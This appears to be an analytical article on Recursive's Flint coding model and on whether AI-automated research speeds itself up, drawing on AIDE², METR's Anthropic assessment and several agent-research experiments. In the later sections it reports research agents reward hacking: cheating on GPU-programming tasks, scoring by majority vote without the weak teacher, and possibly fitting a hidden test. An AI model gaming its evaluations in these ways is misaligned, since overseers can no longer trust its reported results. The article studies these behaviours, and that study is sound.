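Flint has about 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token. An ordinary, or dense, language model runs every token through all its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, reports that Flint's router picks 6 of 256 experts for each token and that one further expert works on every token.

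These figures are consistent if the 256 experts hold about 38.2 billion parameters in total. Six of them would then hold 0.9 billion, and the other 1.6 billion active parameters would be in parts that every token uses, such as attention.

Activating only some of the parameters for each token makes the model faster, because the computer has to fetch only those from memory, and on a laptop this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. But all 40 billion parameters have to be in memory, since the router may pick any expert for the next token. At the usual 16 bits each, they would take up 80 GB.

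Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a small group of parameters shares a scale, a number that multiplies them all. With a scale of 0.1, the parameters 0.12, −0.31 and 0.58 are stored as 1, −3 and 6, and multiplying by the scale gives 0.1, −0.3 and 0.6. Each rounding error is small, but billions of them can make the model worse.

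Digital Magazin's *Recursive Flint in Ollama braucht mehr als 16 GB RAM* gives the size of Flint's standard download as 23 GB, which is 71% smaller than the 16-bit version. That is too big for a computer with 16 GB of memory and leaves only 9 GB free on one with 32 GB. Local Model Watch's *「Flint-v1.1-GGUF」コーディングエージェント向けMoEモデル* (2026) lists 32 GB of video memory as the minimum for the compressed files of a later version.

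### What the Eureka Machine contributed

Recursive describes three pieces of the machine's work in some detail, and all three made Flint faster.

**Architecture.** The research system started from a design with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. This matches the size of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model used in the Mendel Gödel Machine experiments, though Recursive does not say where its baseline came from. The system tried different arrangements of experts and different layer widths. The resulting design has 14% more total parameters but activates 17% fewer per token.

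Recursive says this design "was projected" to give the best combination of speed and coding performance of the designs the research system tested. Training every candidate in full would have cost far too much, so the system presumably predicted the full model's behaviour from cheaper experiments. The company's wider plan also depends on such predictions. Flint is a weak test of them because Recursive did not publish results for a finished model with the original design.

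**Quantization.** The research system then searched for a way to compress the trained model to 4-bit precision. It also compressed the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token, to 4 bits. Developers usually leave that layer at higher precision.

Flint's architecture makes compressing the output layer worthwhile. Suppose that layer has 0.5 billion parameters (an invented figure). At 4 bits, the other 2 billion active parameters take up 1 GB. Left at 16 bits, the output layer would take up another 1 GB, half of what the laptop reads for each token. Compressing it to 4 bits would cut the total from 2 GB to 1.25 GB, which could make the model 60% faster. In a dense model with 30 billion parameters and the same output layer, the total would fall only from 15.75 GB to 15 GB, a speed gain of 5%.

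The research system added a training stage to recover lost accuracy. The stage used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

1. The machine picked a small set of examples to stand in for a larger one.
2. The compressed model wrote responses to them, which the system stored.
3. The 16-bit model acted as the teacher, giving its own probabilities for the tokens in those responses.
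4. The compressed model adjusted its parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The compressed model learned from its own responses, so the teacher could correct the model's mistakes. Recursive reports that this cut the number of training steps almost in half compared with its baseline method. The reduction in computing power may be smaller, since generating the responses and running the teacher also use computing power.

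The final model, in Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 format, scores within 0.7 points of the 16-bit model across the company's benchmarks. *Codex app bypasses Cursor, VS Code on Mac* reports that Nvidia had already used NVFP4 for a 30-billion-parameter model of its own. Other 4-bit formats may lose more or less accuracy.

The research system also wrote kernels, the small GPU programs that SOL-ExecBench had tested in June, for Apple's chips and Nvidia's RTX Spark. A GPU normally runs many separate kernels to produce one token, with short delays between them. For Apple's M4 and M5 chips, the system wrote a "megakernel" that does all the calculations for a token in one program. Nvidia found that the system's code made Flint 55% faster on RTX Spark without any change to the model (Constantin, 2026, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*).

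Each step increased the benefit of the next. The table assumes a laptop that reads 250 GB a second and loses 3 milliseconds per token to delays between kernels. It uses the invented output layer from above and leaves out the memory used by earlier text.

| Version | Read per token | Tokens a second with delays | Tokens a second without delays | Gain from removing delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion active, 16 bits | 6 GB | 37 | 42 | 13% |
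| 2.5 billion active, 16 bits | 5 GB | 43 | 50 | 15% |
| 2.5 billion active, 4 bits except the output layer | 2 GB | 91 | 125 | 38% |
| 2.5 billion active, all 4 bits | 1.25 GB | 125 | 200 | 60% |

A megakernel would barely speed up the first version, which spends most of its time reading memory. But once the model is small, the delays a megakernel would remove take up more than a third of the time.

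杨 gives Flint's speed on short texts as 131 tokens a second on a MacBook with an M4 Pro chip and 156 on RTX Spark. The model slows down as a session grows because it has more earlier text to take into account. By Recursive's measurements, Flint is up to twice as fast as similar models and more than five times as fast as dense models that code about as well.

The company presents this as an example of how the Eureka Machine's improvements build on one another. They do, but they were improvements to Flint and didn't require the Eureka Machine to become a better researcher along the way. The kernels gained more because the earlier steps had removed other causes of delay, which would have been equally true if people had done the work.

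### How good Flint is

Flint scores 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, according to its model card, as reported in Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026). The Darwin Gödel Machine worked on a sample of bug-fixing tasks from the same benchmark, and in 2025 its best agent solved 50% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which runs in data centres. Flint also scores 54.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, and 89.7% on SWE-bench Pro v2.

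Recursive ranks Flint first on these tests among mixture-of-experts models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and about level with the best dense models of 25 to 40 billion. According to 杨, Flint beat models including versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, and on some tests it also beat larger dense models from the Qwen 3.8 and Gemma 4 families.

In February, Agent Community's *Sovereign Swarms and Code-First Agency* (2026) had already reported the same Verified score, 74.2%, for a Qwen model running on local hardware at about 40 tokens a second. Flint improves on that model mainly in speed, though the two speeds may have been measured on different computers.

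The score on SWE-bench Pro v2 is harder to interpret. The Qwen model scored 44.3% on SWE-bench Pro, 30 points lower than on Verified, while Flint scored 89.7% on Pro v2, 15.5 points higher than on Verified. Pro v2 may be easier than the original Pro, in which case the two models' scores are not comparable. Flint may also be unusually well fitted to Pro v2. Recursive mentions "our target benchmarks", and a search optimized for particular tests can find changes that help mostly on those tests. Testing Flint and a few rivals on new tasks of the same kind would distinguish between the two explanations.

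Recursive warns that Flint may need more guidance than the larger closed models, and advises users to break complex work into smaller tasks with explicit instructions. It does not present Flint as a rival to the frontier models.

The main outside test of Flint so far was by a Wired journalist. According to Infobae, Wired used the model for several days on a Mac with 48 GB of memory, and it handled requests for a to-do list, a web-scraping tool and a simple website explaining recursive self-improvement. Those tasks show that the model works but reveal little about how it compares with others. The group behind SWE-bench could run a better test. In February, the group itself ran current models through the benchmark, which the programmer Simon Willison welcomed because results usually come from the labs. Recursive tested Flint with the group's own small agent program, so the group could repeat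 that test with little extra work.

Flint's reliability depended on the agent program it was used with. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, expects a model to write its commands in a particular format, and a command in the wrong format can halt the task. The first version of Flint, which had achieved its high benchmark scores with simpler agent programs, completed only 67% of tasks in Claude Code. Recursive retrained it to use tools more reliably, and version 1.1 completed 93.5%, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Code gratis e senza cloud*.

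### Who did the work

Recursive says that the Eureka Machine "helped develop nearly every part" of what went into building Flint. That could be true even if the machine only suggested a few useful settings for each part and engineers did most of the work. According to Infobae, Socher made a stronger claim to Wired, saying that AI had made and improved almost every aspect of the process.

People appear to have set the goal. The company wanted a fast coding model for local hardware and chose the benchmarks that counted as success. To meet that goal, the research system explored the architectures, found the compression recipe and wrote the kernels. Recursive does not say who decided which designs the system could explore, who checked the results, or how often people intervened. Menow's *Flint, une IA de programmation conçue avec l’aide d’autres agents* reasonably objects to calling Flint the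 work of an AI alone, since a human team was still involved.

The three documented contributions also explain Flint's speed much better than its coding ability. A model's coding ability comes largely from its training data and methods. Recursive says the research system contributed to both, but gives no example as specific as the output layer. The documented problems are unusually well suited to automation because speed and file size are easy to measure, and a compressed model can be compared with the original. Judging whether new training data will make a model better at coding is closer to the research problems that still lack a good evaluator.

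Recursive has not published a comparison with a team that worked without the research system. Flint's four-month development time is hard to judge without knowing how many people worked on it and how much computing power they used. Building the whole model twice would be expensive, but the company could give only the compression problem to engineers with an ordinary coding agent and the same number of GPU-hours, then compare the results. The research system needs to beat that baseline because ordinary agents made large gains on a training task in Prime Intellect's study.

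The saving in training steps comes closest to such a test, but it compares two methods, and engineers might also have found the better one. Outsiders can use the released weights to measure how good Flint is, but the weights contain no record of who proposed what.

### Did the loop close?

The finished Flint could not have helped design itself. The self-improvement loop would be complete only if Flint, or something learned from building it, improved the Eureka Machine and the improved machine then built the next model.

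Flint does not meet the standard for recursive self-improvement that Socher set in July, because it is a separate small model and not the Eureka Machine's next version. In October he still described full recursive self-improvement as a goal for the machine, according to Infobae. Recursive calls Flint a starting point for "building a research process that improves with each model it produces".

It is unclear whether the Eureka Machine now uses Flint, because Recursive's account of Flint's development does not name the language models inside the machine. Flint would be a cheap way to run research agents, since a laptop producing 125 tokens a second could generate almost 11 million a day with no per-token fee. But if the machine currently uses frontier models, replacing them with Flint would probably lead to worse ideas and more mistakes. Flint needs small tasks and explicit instructions, so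 it is better suited to carrying out experiments than to choosing them.

The methods behind Flint may be more useful to the research system than Flint itself. A reliable way to choose an architecture from cheap experiments could help Recursive design a larger model good enough to do research. The compression recipe could make that model cheaper to run. The kernels are less likely to help, because the system tailored them to Flint and to local hardware, while large training runs happen in data centres.

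A Chinese paper from September, described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, ranks self-improving systems on five levels. People lead most of the development at the lower levels. At higher levels, a system finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and eventually it improves the way it improves itself. If the Eureka Machine noticed Flint's failures with Claude Code, traced them to the format of the commands and planned the retraining, it was working at the middle of that scale, which is more impressive than making the kernels faster. IlSoftware.it credits the retraining only to the company, which leaves open whether users reported the failures and engineers planned the fix.

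Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that recursive self-improvement would require an AI to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. The hardware condition seems too strict, because a system could get better at research for some time on the same chips. The testing condition is harder to dismiss, because a model with leading benchmark scores failed a third of its tasks in a popular coding program.

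Infobae reports that Recursive next plans to build more capable local models and the infrastructure to run them. These models could earn money and give the Eureka Machine more practice at building models, but they would bring the company closer to its main goal only if the machine got better at research as a result. Socher says that people will supervise the machine and be able to interrupt it, even if it reaches full recursive self-improvement. Several bills in the US Congress would ban recursive self-improvement outright.

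## Whether automated research speeds itself up

Flint showed that Recursive's system can help build a useful model. The larger plan works only if the system gets better at research faster than research gets harder. If a discovery makes the system 10% better at research but the next problem takes 20% more work, the next discovery will take longer than the last.

### A model of the feedback loop

Two equations express this condition, where A is the efficiency of AI software (how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power) and R is all the research done so far.

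A = R^r

yearly growth of R = a constant × A

In the first equation, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. The second equation assumes that AI does all the research, so a system that is twice as efficient does twice as much research in a year.

The percentage growth of A is then r times the percentage growth of R, which is proportional to A/R. Since R equals A^(1/r), growth is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), and each doubling of A multiplies it by

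2^(1 − 1/r)

With r = 1.2 the factor is 1.12, so each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. With r = 0.7 it is 0.74, so each doubling takes about 35% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
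| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 3.3 years | 14.5 years | 53 years |

The first two doublings look fairly similar in all three rows, so r is hard to estimate from a year or two of fast progress. The top row, taken literally, reaches infinite efficiency after about nine years because the model leaves out physical limits.

Estimates of r vary widely. Bloom and his colleagues' figures for computer chips imply an r of about 5, because chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled about four times. Their figures for the whole US economy imply about 0.3. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). That range allows either an explosion or a slowdown. It is hard to narrow because AI companies have added researchers and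 computing power at the same time, and the record does not separate their effects.

### Computing power and experiment time

The second equation's assumptions favor the plan. A more efficient system can write code faster and train a given model on fewer GPUs, but it still has to wait for experiments on large models.

To allow for this, suppose yearly research grows with A^φ, where φ is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of A multiplies growth by 2^(φ − 1/r), and progress speeds up only if φ × r is greater than 1. If φ is 0.5, doubling efficiency makes research only 41% faster, so even with r = 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last.

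Recursive's agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows how this limit could constrain the company. In Amazon's announcement, an AWS executive said that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute" because every research loop generates the next experiment. But the agreement is for a fixed $410 million. Spread evenly over four years (an assumed term) at $3 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 3,900 GPUs running continuously. If demand doubled every year instead, annual spending would rise from $27 million in the first year to $219 million in the fourth, using up the same total. A fifth year would cost $437 million, more than the whole agreement.

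Evidence that Recursive's AI improves itself has to come from systems that do better on the same budget. Recursive could also speed up its research by raising money for more GPUs, but that would not demonstrate self-improvement.

The evaluator can also limit progress before computing power does. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how self-improving agents slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. After that, more research brings no measurable gain, even if GPUs are still available.

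### A research agent that rewrites research agents

Weco AI, which develops research agents, has run one of the most direct tests of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner one.

The inner agent receives a program, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, solving problems from programming contests and improving the software of other agents. It sees one score while it works but is graded on hidden data. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and rewrites the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade on the hidden data. Every version has the same budget, so none can get a higher grade by spending more.

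In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven replaced the version in use. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs produced two and four successful rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the grading tasks.

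Reward hacking also fell, although nobody had selected for that. Across 38 cases on a set of GPU-programming tasks, the starting agent cheated in 55%, the final agent in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. The final agent therefore cheated in only about three fewer cases than the engineers' agent.

However, the engineers' agent stayed in the outer role and did all the rewriting in that run. The run therefore produced a better research agent but didn't show whether that agent was also better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They moved the inner agent from step 47 to the outer role and compared it with the engineers' agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point.

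The average final grades were 0.780 for the promoted agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The promoted agent may have been quicker, since it got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40. But Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs, and they could not afford more runs.

Matching the result of two years of engineering is respectable, but compounding requires beating it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 11-point lead over a fixed improver is still better evidence of compounding, although that system started from a much weaker agent.

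### The speed-up at Anthropic

AIDE² changed only the software around a language model. METR, the evaluator that had studied the speedrun, examined an entire AI developer in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

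METR's main finding was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so one year had brought roughly two years of progress at the old rate. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not be surprised even if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

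The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR puts AI's share of the acceleration at perhaps 80% but calls that figure uncertain. If the acceleration is the extra 0.9 in a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9, and AI alone would have Anthropic's models improving 1.7 times as fast as before.

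Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that technique, so progress could have sped up without any AI doing research. Reasoning models cannot fully explain the acceleration at Anthropic, because they had arrived during the earlier period that METR used for comparison. But METR accepts that other causes probably contributed substantially in late 2025. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, and the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check.

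Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half (waiting for training runs, say) unchanged, the company would work only 1.8 times as fast overall.

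Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, but accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to verify.

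Progress compounds only if each new model speeds up research again, so even a true doubling of speed is not enough on its own. METR sees a significant risk of compounding because it found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Mowshowitz draws a bolder conclusion from the report, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes that AI will move from helping researchers to replacing them. He adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so sceptical forecasts have been inaccurate so far. CNA reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of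 training.

The result supports Recursive's decision to automate AI research more than its use of open-ended search. Anthropic got its speed-up mainly from researchers using its models as assistants.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued the opposite in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion. He estimated that even if AI did all the research, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to φ × r in the model above, that product would be between 0.1 and 0.2, but it needs to be at least 1.

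Part of Naam's evidence is a gap between how AI performs on benchmarks and in real research. OpenAI published figures on how often its models finished internal research tasks without human help. The models succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they could finish 80% of the time stayed at roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year. Based on benchmarks, Naam would have expected about four hours from GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI helped with or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own.

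The 86% success rate on short tasks is more worrying than it looks, because long projects are made up of many such tasks. A project of ten tasks would succeed only 22% of the time if any failure ended the project and failures were independent of each other.

In practice, an agent can often recover from a failure by running a test, noticing the error and trying again. Complete independence may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a researcher who corrects an agent twice a day can still get far more done than one who works without one. METR's later report describes a company working this way at nearly double its old speed. Naam's figures are good evidence that people are still needed, but weaker evidence of how much AI speeds them up.

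METR's result does not refute him either, since a weak loop can still produce one large speed-up before it fades. Smith called himself agnostic in his introduction, saying the case rests on many assumptions. He expects AI to become superhuman at most things with or without an explosion. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Research problems with a score

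Anthropic has also tested how far agents can get on a research problem by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work out how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. This AI safety problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves.

The agents had a clear score, the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

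(trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

As an example with invented figures, if a teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a student that learns from the teacher and is right 70% of the time recovers 0.5 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

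The comparison was not quite equal, because the people were adjusting known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the same hidden test, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test. But the best method also worked on separate sets of maths and programming problems, where the researchers allowed only its settings to change. A second method worked on the maths problems but failed on the programming ones.

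The agents found ways to cheat that the researchers had not foreseen. On the maths problems, for example, they picked the most common answer, which was often right, and so could score well without using the weak teacher.

When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly. The small gain is the experiment's most worrying result for Recursive, because its plan depends on discoveries made with little compute carrying over to large models.

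Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If so, faster agents will help most in the parts of AI research where reliable evaluations already exist.

### Research problems without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that have no such score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble its training data. The papers' own authors then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, agents could not find the answers online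 or remember them from training.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate GPU budget. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the finished papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

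Both agents gave up on their best ideas too soon. The personas agent had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests with artificial data. It then spent most of the remaining 110 hours arguing that no good detector was possible, and finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

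Feedback did not help much. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. A repeat of the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, although that agent used its whole budget in just over two days.

After the first pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the agents by fixing the software around them. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them solved the main problems. AIDE² did better at a similar job, plausibly because a hidden grade determined which of its 99 rewrites to keep.

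Several things limit how far this result generalises. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The task also required a paper, so an agent with no result could not just say so. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. Still, the agents' failings were obvious enough that a more generous grader would probably have rejected the papers too.

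A more serious reply is that AI progress may not need research on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they do not know how much of that progress depends on such research and how much on improving known scores. Anthropic's speed-up suggests that a company can make a lot of progress by improving known scores, at least when people choose the questions.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives agents the research direction that a scientist chose for the original study, so a bad result points to poor execution rather than a poor idea. The personas and TabPFN agents executed well but chose poor directions, so they would need a test of how well they choose what to study.

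### Would an archive help?

An archive is meant to help when agents settle too early on one direction. A search that kept all six of the TabPFN agent's approaches could have returned to each for another 18 hours in the remaining time.

Two of the experiments suggest that variety helps. Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents without instructions and another in which each agent started from a different research direction. The first team soon crowded into a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers, while the second stayed varied, improved faster and finished with a higher score. In AIDE², the starting agent always built on its best program so far, but the rewrites replaced that rule. Although Weco had not told the system to value variety, the final agent divides its time among five strategies, from cautious to radical, and every five steps it continues its best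 program under a different strategy.

Neither system is quite an archive, though, because people supplied the nine starting directions and the five strategies are fixed. Weco cannot say which of the final agent's parts account for its gains. AIDE²'s outer loop found this varied search rule using the greedy method, always rewriting the best agent.

How much an archive would have helped the TabPFN agent depends on why its tests failed. Suppose a quick test wrongly rejects a good idea half the time. A search that tests each idea once loses half of its good ideas, while one that gives rejected ideas up to two more tests loses only one in eight. Retesting works if the errors are due to chance. If every test uses the same unsuitable data, a good idea will fail all three times, and keeping it in the archive won't help. The agent would have to design a better test, which takes the kind of judgment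 that both agents lacked.

The missing comparison between Recursive's full system and a simple keep-or-undo search would be most useful on unpublished research questions like these, with graders who did not know which system wrote each paper. Recursive's benchmarks so far could not have revealed this weakness, because they test every idea with the same five-minute training run, which a person has already judged to be a good test.
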